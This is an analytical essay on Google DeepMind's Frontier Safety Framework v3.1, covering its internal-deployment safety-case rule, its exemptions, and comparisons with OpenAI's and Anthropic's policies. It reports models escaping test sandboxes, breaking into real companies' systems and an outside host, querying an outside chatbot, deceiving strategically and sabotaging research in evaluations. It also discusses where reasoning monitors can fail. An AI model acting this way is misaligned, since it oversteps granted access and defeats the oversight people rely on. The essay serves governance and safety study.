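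Version 3.1 makes the acceptance criteria firmer in one respect. It drops the words "for example", which had let Google accept a model on grounds it hadn't listed, and keeps only "if". The conditions themselves remain flexible. Google can still "otherwise assess" that a model's security is adequate when that security falls short of the recommended level, and the list of considerations for judging deployment mitigations still begins with "such as".

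### Who makes the decision

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three councils as examples of those that would approve a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold: its own AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. It left approval of the safety case to an unnamed "corporate governance body". Version 3.0 dropped the names of the councils.

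Version 3.1 has a new governance section of one short paragraph, in which Google DeepMind describes its structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI author, calls the section thin and says readers can't tell from it who makes each decision, how disagreements are escalated and settled, or who has the power to stop a deployment.

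Google has described parts of the structure elsewhere:

- The Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind reviews model launches and approves releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026).
- The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews ethics and safety assessments and puts mitigations in place, as Google DeepMind (2025) explained that December.
- The AGI Safety Council analyzes risks from AGI and recommends safety measures, as Google DeepMind (2025) explained that April. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, led it at the time. Version 2.0 also gave it the job of periodically reviewing how the company was implementing the framework.
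- The AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board, gives advice on long-term risks and opportunities.

These descriptions answer part of the criticism by showing that Google has standing bodies and that at least one of them can approve a release. The Launch Review forum is the most likely candidate for the governance function. The glossary of version 3.1 defines an internal deployment as a kind of "model release", which would bring it within the forum's stated role. But Google describes the forum in the context of launching models and products, and doesn't connect it to safety cases for internal use. The Responsibility and Safety Council could instead be the body that reviews them.

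The reviewing body's powers matter more than its name. An internal deployment has no launch date or waiting customers, and the people who want the model may be the reviewers' own colleagues. Reviewers need the authority to delay such a deployment, enough time to study the case, and protection from managers whose projects would suffer. Google could publish these arrangements without revealing anything about a particular model. It could also say whether one objection can stop a deployment or whether a senior executive can overrule it.

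### Outside reviewers and publication

Google doesn't have to show the safety case to anybody outside the company under either version of the rule. Google DeepMind may involve external experts as needed, but it doesn't specify when it would do so or what they would see. The outside groups Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode tested Gemini 3, and the Google DeepMind report on Gemini 4 has sections on independent external testing. Such testers can find dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, but they can't judge whether an internal deployment is acceptable unless Google also shows them its argument and explains what the model will be doing.

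The framework's disclosure provision doesn't fill the gap. Google aims to inform government authorities if a model at a critical capability level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The governance function approves a safety case only after concluding that mitigations have made the risk acceptable, so the provision probably wouldn't apply to an approved model. Outsiders would then hear nothing in the cases where an overconfident approval would do the most damage. The confidential summaries that Google must give California under SB 53 may contain some of the same information, but they don't have to include the whole argument.

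Internal reviewers have the advantage of being able to see confidential code, question the developers and order another test the same afternoon. A company also has good reason not to publish details of its monitoring, because they could help somebody defeat it. These are reasons to restrict access to parts of a safety case, but not to exclude every outsider. Barrett and colleagues suggest publishing the structure of the argument, stating openly where evidence is missing, and showing the sensitive parts to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

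Anthropic tried something close to this with its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assessed the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4. The company published the report with some redactions, together with reviews by an internal team and by METR. No decision under Anthropic's safety policy depended on the report, because the model hadn't reached the relevant threshold. The report is therefore better evidence that outside review is practical than that a company would accept an unfavorable review. The GovAI author notes that Anthropic has since said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions, and recommends that Google DeepMind make similarly specific commitments.

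## What the rule leaves out: training, limited internal use and testing

Most of the limits on the review come from a few words in section 1.3.5 of version 3.1, where Google DeepMind lists its conditions for accepting a model's risk. They exempt much of what happens to a model before release:

| Exempt activity | Wording in version 3.1 | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Training and other further development | "not further development" | Security mitigations, general safety practice and response plans |
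| Internal use that isn't high-risk | "only for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment" | The same |
| Internal use of a model that has reached only misuse levels | "not internal deployment or further development" | The same, plus baseline controls on employees |
| Any use of a model below every threshold | "deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" | General safety practice, and a response plan if the model reaches an alert threshold |

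These activities are outside the review because Google DeepMind exempts them from its condition on deployment mitigations, but its condition on security still applies. If Google finds that a partly trained model has reached an ML research level, it doesn't need a safety case to continue training, but it must make sure the weights are adequately protected. This protection may include preventing any one person from accessing the weights alone at the acceleration level, and isolating the weights at the automation level. These measures also make it harder for a model to copy itself out of Google's systems.

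General safety practice covers training, limited internal use and testing. In a footnote to version 3.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind cautioned against assuming that a model below every critical level would have no safeguards, since the company applies safety and security measures throughout a model's life, including during training. A model that reaches an alert threshold also gets a response plan, whatever Google is using it for. But nobody has to approve these measures before any of these activities starts, and the framework contains no test of whether the measures are good enough.

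### Training and other further development

The glossary of version 3.1 has no entry for "further development". The term would ordinarily include training a model, adjusting it afterwards and testing new versions. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error, the model itself does a great deal. It may write and run code, search for information or work with other agents. An agent that fixes a bug as a training exercise takes much the same actions as one that fixes a bug for an engineer.

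Training can involve a lot of model activity. A run with 4 million half-hour exercises, for example, would take up 2 million copy-hours, a third of the yearly total for the code assistant in the five test deployments. A model in training hasn't finished its safety training, so it might misbehave more often. At three times the code assistant's rate, it would misbehave as many times in one run as the code assistant does in a year. The potential harm would depend mainly on what the model could reach from its training environment.

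It is also unclear where development ends and deployment begins. Suppose a model at an ML research level writes the training exercises for its own next version and grades the results. This is further development of the model, which is exempt, but it also automates machine learning research, one of Google DeepMind's two examples of a high-risk internal deployment. The best reading is probably that training the next version is development and using the current one to run the training is deployment. Google would then need a review only for the deployment. Version 3.1 doesn't settle this question, which will matter more as models take over more of their own training.

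### Models that reach only misuse levels

Version 3.0 required deployment mitigations for the misuse levels "only for external deployment, not further development", so readers had to infer that internal use was exempt. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind explicitly exempts internal deployment, relying on its baseline controls to deal with insiders. The exemption also covers the new tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

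Access restrictions probably reduce the risk from insiders more than background checks do. Suppose that one in 50,000 of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use a powerful model for a serious attack. If every employee had access, the expected number of such people with access would be 3.7, or 1.85 if background checks had kept out half of them. If only 500 people had access, the expected number would be 0.01 even without background checks. Google DeepMind's reasoning is therefore fairly convincing for a model used by a small group, but much less so for one used by the whole company. The exemption is the same in both cases. Google DeepMind says it monitors for future risks from insiders, but it doesn't say that wider access would prompt a new decision.

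Background checks also don't stop an outsider who steals an employee's login. To protect model weights, Google recommends an enhanced security level at each misuse level, with measures that may include dedicated insider-risk teams, checks of training data for tampering and round-the-clock incident response. These measures are useful, but someone with a working login can get a model's help with an attack without touching its weights.

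OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 2026. By contrast with Google, it gives its own staff the same filters against cyber attacks and biological weapons as the public gets, according to a detailed account by a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Such filters can frustrate security researchers doing legitimate work, and Google may have had that drawback in mind. But OpenAI already has the filters for its public products, so extending them to staff should take fairly little extra work.

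### Models that Google never releases

Google DeepMind deems a model below every threshold acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities" to contribute much to significant or severe harm. That is reasonable if Google has assessed the model recently and the tests were good. The weak point is the timing of the assessment. Version 3.1 promises a full one "prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model, which sets a deadline for any model on its way to customers. For a model that stays inside the company, the deadline never arrives:

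1. Google trains a model for its own researchers and has no plan to release it.
2. There is no first external deployment, so no assessment falls due.
3. Without an assessment, Google may not discover that the model has reached an ML research level.
4. Without that discovery, nobody has to prepare a safety case, however risky the model's work is.

The same gap exists for models that Google does release, until Google assesses them. If engineers begin using a model in February and Google assesses it in May for a June launch, the model could do three months of sensitive work before anyone checks it against the capability levels.

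Other statements in version 3.1 suggest earlier checks. Google DeepMind writes that it manages risk "as appropriate, throughout the model development process", and that its approach lets it monitor a model's capabilities over the whole lifecycle. Neither statement requires Google to finish an assessment by a particular date, because "as appropriate" leaves the timing to Google and the second statement only describes what Google is able to monitor. Google may well assess its internal models early as a routine practice anyway.

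The closest thing to a schedule is a lighter check that Google typically runs after each new round of post-training, the training that follows a model's main run. The check looks for important gains since the last version that had a full assessment, using evidence such as general benchmark scores. An entirely new model has no earlier version to compare against. Google DeepMind says the check is meant to decide whether a later version needs another full assessment before external deployment. Version 3.0 of the framework allowed reassessments to stop once Google had deployed a more capable model, although employees might still be using the old one. Version 3.1 removed that cut-off.

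Section 1.3.5 probably doesn't close the gap. Google accepts a model as below every threshold when an assessment "indicates" this, so a strict reader could argue that a model with no assessment hasn't qualified for any use. But the same sentence covers further development, so on this reading Google couldn't continue training a new model without first assessing it, which Google DeepMind is unlikely to have meant.

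The periodic assessments at the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness offer better protection because they don't depend on a release. However, they begin only after someone has established that a model "has reached" that level, and Google DeepMind doesn't specify how often they take place.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation with risk assessment requirements as its first element. Companies would have to complete an assessment each time they "commence training or internal deployment of a new frontier model". Lifland (2026) quotes and supports this passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Google could adopt the internal deployment part of this firmer duty simply by replacing "first external deployment" with "first deployment". It would then have to assess its research models before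 employees used them, including models it never meant to sell.

### The Gemini break-ins

In May 2026, a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models, was running the test before deployment. Gemini was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular had mistakenly used a name that matched a real internet domain, and had left internet access open in some test environments. In one run, the model guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two, it found login details in public repositories and used them.

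Google said that the model caused no damage and stopped once it worked out that the companies were real. Google also said that this wasn't a case of misalignment. Stopping is evidence in the model's favor, but it had already entered the systems by then.

The internal part of Google's rule would almost certainly not have applied, because Irregular isn't part of Google. The test fits better under "low-risk external deployments", for which version 3.1 gives the example of "a small number of trusted testers". For those, Google may skip the full capability assessment if the governance function finds that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a tracked or critical level. So the test may have needed some approval under the external part of the rule, or Google may have regarded it as a step in developing the model, which would have made it exempt. Neither Sabin nor Xinhua reports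 which version of Gemini was involved or how Google classified the test.

If the governance function did consider such a test, it could easily have focused on misuse and missed the danger, which came from what the model could reach. A handful of trusted testers are unlikely to misuse a model, so that review would have found little to worry about. A safety case would have helped only if it had included a claim that the model couldn't get onto the internet, and if somebody had checked that claim in the actual test environment.

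Google also seems to have learned of the break-ins late. Irregular told Sabin that it notified the relevant AI companies in late July, about two months after the break-ins. If Google first heard about them from that notice, a safety case reviewed in June would have relied on an incident record that was missing three break-ins. Google publicly confirmed them on September 18.

The harm in these incidents was also far below the level the framework addresses. Sabin describes the techniques as basic, and a model can guess passwords without being near any critical capability level. The incidents are better evidence of how often test environments fail than of whether Google has set its thresholds correctly.

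### OpenAI's escapes and training pauses

OpenAI had more serious incidents in 2026. Google's rule doesn't bind OpenAI, but one can still ask how it would have applied to the same events at Google.

In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was for internal research and OpenAI had no plans to release it, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". On August 18, it announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest model it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also connected the slowdown to an unreleased model's escape from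 its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

The rule probably wouldn't have covered an event like this at Google, for two reasons. An internal evaluation doesn't closely resemble either example of a high-risk deployment, which are security construction and automated research. And with no release planned, Google would have had no deadline for assessing the model. The definition doesn't require Google to classify such an evaluation as high-risk, but it is broad enough that a cautious manager could have done so, since a model that attacks computer systems for practice has an obvious potential to attack real ones.

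The second escape happened during training on September 20, when an agent working on an information-search exercise gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the agent kept working for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also links the pause to this escape.

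Google's review wouldn't have applied here, even if the model had reached both ML research levels, because training counts as further development, which the review doesn't cover. The framework's security condition wouldn't have dealt with the main problem either, since it protects the weights and the agent was only asking a chatbot for help. Google would have depended on its general safety practice and any response plan already in place.

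It is harder to judge whether a review would have prevented the escape. OpenAI believed it had closed off the environment, and reviewers reading a description of it might have believed so too. People or another model trying to break out before training began would have had a better chance of finding the fault. OpenAI now has several of its strongest models continually try to get through its barriers. It has also built a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That figure isn't comparable with the two and a half hours in September, because it doesn't include the time people take to decide to give the order.

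### OpenAI's staged review

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on monitoring and on keeping the model in an isolated environment. In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work outside isolation, and it may be able to reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and relies more on the model's alignment from that point.

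Before the change, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and whether people can effectively monitor it. Some tests replay records of employees' past work with OpenAI's coding tool to see how the new model would behave. After the change, OpenAI monitors everything the model does, watching especially for attempts to send confidential data out of the company. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

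The main advantage over Google's rule is that the trigger is a fairly definite event. OpenAI only has to know that a model is about to leave isolation, and doesn't have to show that it has accelerated research or that a project is high-risk. Four of the five test deployments (the code assistant, the research assistant, the agent team and the access-control project) would need a review if they ran outside isolation. The one-day evaluation could run in isolation and wouldn't need one. A model built only for employees would also need a review, which would mostly close the gap for unreleased models.

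It wouldn't disappear completely, because a company can do a great deal of research without taking a model out of isolation. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Such a group could also work on better training methods, and the results could leave isolation even if the model didn't. OpenAI's review is also internal, like Google's, so an outsider can't easily tell how demanding it is.

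### Anthropic's waiting period

Anthropic's alternative takes less judgment. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a waiting period as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research into making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The commitment doesn't require Anthropic to test the model or reach any conclusion about it during those two weeks.

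| | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A model at a relevant level is about to go into high-risk internal use | A frontier model is about to leave isolation | Training ends on a model that advances the frontier |
| What has to happen | The governance function accepts the remaining risk | The model and its safeguards pass a safety review | Fourteen days pass |
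| Which work has to wait | High-risk internal use | All staff use outside isolation | Research to improve future models |

Anthropic's two-week wait avoids Google's timing problem with the acceleration level because it begins before anybody has used the model for the research in question. But it covers only that kind of research, so Anthropic could have a new model work on its security systems on the first day without breaking this commitment. The wait also doesn't require Anthropic to learn anything more about the model before giving it to every researcher once the two weeks are over.

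Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that AI passes beyond Anthropic's control after six more generations of models, so the waits would give the world 84 extra days (6 × 14). He is deliberately generous in assuming that no progress happens during each wait. In practice, researchers would still have the previous model. If that model lets them work at 1.8 times the normal speed and the new one at 2 times, a 14-day wait loses only 1.4 days of progress at the new speed (14 × (1 − 1.8/2)). If the new model is twice as useful as the old one, the loss is seven days.

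Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a little more positive. In the group's modeling, a 14-day wait maintained throughout a rapid takeoff in AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that a wait as short as Anthropic's is more useful for practice and early testing than for slowing AI down. Google could carry out its assessment during a fixed wait, which would also set a deadline for assessing unreleased models.

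### Should training need a review?

OpenAI now favors something like a review before training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September escape, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI describes that as a long-term aim because it is so hard to argue rigorously about AI models.

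The idea of controls on development is older than Google's rule. METR lists commitments to halt development among the common elements of frontier safety policies, and Google DeepMind's first framework contained one. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" capability level, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at that level, which OpenAI describes as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Google's rule wouldn't require a safety case during development for a model that had reached only Google's cyber level.

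There are good safety reasons to require a review before internal deployment. OpenAI points out that research models haven't completed the safety training and reviews needed for release, that researchers sometimes run them in much larger groups than customers do, and that training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. Both of OpenAI's model escapes happened before internal deployment, so a review at that stage would have come too late for either. A model may also learn bad behavior in training that later tests fail to reveal.

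The most practical objection to requiring a safety case for training is that the evidence for an ordinary one doesn't exist yet. Nobody can test the finished model's abilities or propensities before a run starts, and test results from partway through may soon be out of date. Developers also repair models by training them further. If Google found that a model was deceiving its users but couldn't train it until a safety case had passed, Google would be unable to use the model or fix it.

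Lifland thinks governments should have the power to block internal training and deployment, although he expects disputed judgment calls to be unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. To slow AI progress, he would rather limit the computing power used for AI research than block models at certain capability levels until their safeguards improve. Such limits are probably easier to check, but they don't address the risk of a model escaping a badly built sandbox, which can happen in a small training run as well as a large one.

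A review that took months could also cause a company to fall behind its competitors, and would give it a strong reason to approve weak arguments. Amodei raises a similar concern about stopping AI development, which he believes is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

A narrower requirement would avoid most of these objections. Before a reinforcement learning run, Google could require a safety case about the training environment alone, with evidence that the model can't reach outside systems, that monitoring works and that staff can stop the run quickly. Testers wouldn't need to know how capable the model will be, provided they assume it will be very capable. Repairs could continue inside any environment that had already passed.

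The extra work should be manageable, since the environment changes less than the models do. Suppose Google starts four such runs a year and a full review takes three weeks. Four full reviews would take 84 days. If Google did one full review and the other three covered only what had changed, at three days each, the total would be 30 days, and Google could do much of that work while preparing the runs. It would also have to decide which models were capable enough to need a review, and the existing alert thresholds would be a sensible place to start.

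## Whether the rule has applied to any Gemini model

Google's findings indicate that neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 4 Argon reached an ML research level, so Google didn't have to review a safety case before deploying either model internally. It is less clear whether the rule has applied to the Gemini 4 models that followed Argon, or to any models Google hasn't released.

Google can review a safety case in private, so a model without a published one may never have needed a review, or may have needed one and passed. To tell which, outsiders have to look at what Google reports about the model's capabilities. Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that model came out before the rule existed.

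### Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025, two months after version 3.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the critical capability levels and was acceptable for deployment. For the ML research levels, the deciding evidence was the model's score on RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research tasks. Google DeepMind used five of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro did about twice as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on two of them and about the same on the other three. Its combined score was still "substantially below" the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's discussion of the results gives no number for either, so readers can't tell how large the gap was.

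Outside testers, whom Google DeepMind doesn't name in this report, looked at internal use more directly. They tested whether the model could cause a catastrophe by sabotaging research on its successors while working inside an AI company. The model was better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models but didn't consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. The testers concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm on its own during internal deployment, and Google's experts agreed.

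This amounts to a short inability argument for internal use, although the rule didn't require one. The argument was reasonable in November 2025, but it can't have stayed reasonable for long, since the same tests showed that each generation of models was better at sabotage than the last.

Google initially couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but later analysis confirmed that it hadn't. If Google were similarly unsure about an ML research level, the rule, read strictly, would let researchers keep using the model for high-risk work during the analysis.

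### Gemini 4 Argon

For the Argon report, eleven months later, Google DeepMind also examined how AI had changed its own research. It found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. It did find that AI was automating some components of the work, with people still involved.

Acceleration level 1 requires a substantial speed-up and automation level 1 requires full automation, so these two findings make it hard to conclude that Argon had reached either. The main doubt is about the automation level. If replacing a single team is enough to reach it, a model could do that while people stayed involved everywhere else, and company-wide figures wouldn't show it.

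According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes needed people to guide the AI repeatedly or contribute work of their own.

AI can write most of a lab's code without making its research much faster, because writing code is only part of the work. In 2025, for example, Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1% (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Making a part 23% faster removes about 19% of the time it takes (1 − 1/1.23), so that part must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time. Speeding it up further couldn't have saved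 more than that 5%. Similarly, faster coding saves little time if researchers spend most of the month waiting for experiments to finish.

Google DeepMind also relied on an internal index of model capabilities, which had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment rather than to AI speeding up the research.

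A steady index is good evidence that no large acceleration had been going on for long. It is weaker evidence about the most recent months, because an acceleration that had just started could also produce a score above the trend. Google's explanation is plausible, but its strength depends on how much of the gap extra computing power can account for. Suppose the trend predicted a score of 100 and a model scored 106. If past models had gained 3 points for each doubling of computing power, and this one had one more doubling than the trend assumed, the extra computing power would explain 3 of the 6 points. The other 3 could have come from better organization, AI or luck.

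The acceleration level also has a timing problem. Argon can have contributed to Google's research only after staff began using it, so a finding about the company's progress up to Argon's release is largely about earlier models. It shows that those models hadn't substantially accelerated Google's research by then. Google could only predict how much Argon itself would accelerate research after months of wide use.

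### Kavukcuoglu's remark about self-improvement

On November 29, 2026, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August. The Arabic version, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Morris, 2026), reports that Kavukcuoglu attributed the lab's recent leap in capabilities and its faster releases to self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop AI. The News International reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor. According to Faisal, the interview does not directly quote him using that phrase or give a figure for how much the technique helped.

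The remark is consistent with the finding of no significant acceleration, because the two involve different comparisons. AI is a major factor if Google's progress would have been much slower without it, whereas the acceleration level is measured against historical rates. Suppose an index of progress rose by 10 points last year through human effort alone. This year the easy improvements have run out, so people working alone would manage only 6 points, but AI adds 4, bringing the total to 10 again. AI is responsible for 40% of this year's progress, but the rate of progress is the same as last year's.

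Faster releases don't necessarily mean faster progress either. Google released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) in the 36 days from October 13 to November 18. Morris reports that Google tuned them to different balances of speed and depth, so the quick releases may partly reflect a decision to offer more variants. The other three came out after Argon, and Kavukcuoglu may have had their results in mind.

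The two accounts of what caused the gains are harder to reconcile. In the Argon report, Google DeepMind attributed an unusually good score to computing power and organizational investment. About six weeks later, its chief attributed much of the lab's recent leap to self-improvement. If that leap includes Argon, either the report understated AI's contribution or the interview overstated it.

Some of what Kavukcuoglu said is closer to the report. Morris quotes him as saying that the lab hadn't become good overnight. He said that six or seven months earlier, it had identified the investments it needed and made the right bets, which then succeeded one by one. That would put the decisions in about April or May, before most of the rise in heavily AI-written code. Self-improvement may have been one of the bets, in which case the explanations based on AI and investment overlap.

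Both accounts came from people with something at stake. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had lost about half a trillion dollars in market value in a single day in October, when investors balked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI that year, so its AI chief had good reason to tell a newspaper that the technology was improving itself. But Google also had a reason to find no substantial acceleration, because finding it would have obliged the company to review a safety case and consider much stricter security.

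The report is stronger evidence than the interview on whether research accelerated, because it includes measurements and the interview doesn't. Still, the remark is a good reason for Google to repeat those measurements for its later models and publish the results. If the index has stayed above its old trend through Neon, anyone who attributes the rise to more computing power will have to account for several scores instead of one.

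### Carbon and the research agents

Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and long-horizon tasks, which take many steps over a long time. Long-horizon ability is especially relevant to the automation level, but RE-Bench's short tasks barely test it.

The Argon findings therefore don't settle Carbon's status. If the two models share an original training run, Google could rely on the Argon assessment after a lighter check. Otherwise, Carbon would normally have needed its own full assessment before release. The same applies to Hydrogen and Neon. At the end of November, The News International and Faisal were still using the Argon report for their figures on AI's role in Google's research.

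Google DeepMind has probably already begun the kind of internal use that version 3.1 calls high-risk. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) covers a November 19 episode of the lab's podcast, in which Kavukcuoglu said that AI agents control part of the computing power set aside for developing the next generations of Gemini and use it to run experiments. He also said the lab was still far from a complete cycle in which AI could develop successive generations without people. Google hasn't disclosed how much of the computing power the agents control.

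Agents that run experiments for the next Gemini closely match the glossary's example of automating machine learning research. They also resemble the agent team in the five test deployments, though nothing in the podcast suggests that they work without supervision. If Google classifies this use as high-risk, the agents are exempt from the safety case requirement only because its models have been found to remain below the ML research levels. If that finding changed, Google would have to decide whether to stop work already under way during the review.

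It would be useful to publish the share of computing power that the agents control. An interruption would be a minor inconvenience if the share were 1%, but at 40% it would disrupt the development of the next model and put much more pressure on the governance function to approve the safety case quickly.

### The tracked level and loss of control

The agents may need a different approval if the model running them has reached the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. The governance function must then accept the remaining risk before any high-risk internal use. This requirement was in effect by the time Google published the Argon report, but it didn't exist when Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro.

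Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the nearly identical exploratory level in version 3.0. It solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. But outside evaluators found that it had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that the model was too weak at stealth and situational awareness for this to be at all likely to cause severe harm.

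That reply wouldn't work for a model at the tracked level, and such a model would have difficulty passing the safety case review based on its propensities alone if it had Gemini 3 Pro's record of deception.

In the Argon report, Google DeepMind assesses the tracked level separately from the critical levels. The result for the tracked level determines whether Google needed approval to let Argon automate research. The report then gives a broader assessment of loss-of-control risk in about eleven pages, including its scope and key assumptions. News coverage by The News International, Faisal and Radar Digital concentrated on code and self-improvement and left out the results of both assessments.

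The scope of an assessment matters for internal use because an assessment of a customer chatbot would reveal little about research agents that can start experiments. The assumptions also matter, and a common one is that people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

The Gemini 3 Pro report shows how much can depend on that assumption. Google DeepMind found that 99.98% of the model's reasoning transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about its output. These figures are excellent for ordinary monitoring, but about 1,500 in a million transcripts would still fail the second test. A monitor would miss very little if those failures were random, but the average would be misleading if they were concentrated in cases where the model was concealing something. Google DeepMind also warns that the legibility of a model's reasoning may be fragile, so figures from one model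 can't safely be assumed to hold for the next.

### What outsiders can check

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* analyzes reports from several companies, including the Gemini 3 Pro report. It proposes judging a report by whether an outside reader can follow the reasoning from a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the mitigations, and finally to an account of the remaining risk. Where the reader can't follow a step, the report provides only a summary of the company's judgment.

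For a model that hasn't reached a critical level, only the first link decides whether the rule applies. Outsiders can check parts of it:

| Question | What outsiders can check | What they can't check without Google's help |
|---|---|---|
| Was Gemini 3 Pro below the ML research levels? | Its performance on RE-Bench | The alert threshold, and how internal versions performed |
| Had Google's research accelerated by October 2026? | Public test scores of successive Gemini models | The internal index and the records of code changes |
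| Why did Argon score above the trend? | Alphabet's total spending on AI | How much extra computing power went into Argon, and what it contributed |
| Has an unreleased model reached a level? | Almost nothing | Its existence, its abilities and its uses |

Public scores are a useful check on whether Google's research has accelerated. If it had become three times as fast, Google's released models would probably start improving unusually quickly, and independent testers would notice. But they would see the change only after Google had finished and released the models, and they couldn't tell whether AI had caused it. They would also miss an acceleration whose results Google kept for internal use.

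The code figures are harder to interpret from outside. Suppose a change counts as heavily AI-written once AI has produced about 75% of it. If a team's typical change went from 70% AI-written to 80%, most of its work would newly count as heavily AI-written, although AI's average contribution had grown by only 10 percentage points. The rise from 44% to 91% may therefore exaggerate how much the work changed. The 88% figure would hide differences in how much engineers contributed if it counts a change that needed two short prompts the same way as one that an engineer largely rewrote.

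The biggest gap concerns models that never leave the company. Google publishes its capability findings when it releases a model, so the public can't tell whether any research model kept for employees has reached an ML research level. If one has, the public also can't tell whether it passed a review before it was put to use or missed one it should have had.

Giving independent researchers access, as Anthropic has done with METR, would help answer the questions in the table. More simply, Google could show outsiders whether the rule had ever applied by publishing twice a year how many models, released or not, had reached an ML research level, and how many internal deployments the governance function had approved, refused or sent back. Those numbers could be zero for years. They would reveal no technical secrets, and outsiders would learn of the first review without waiting for a product launch.
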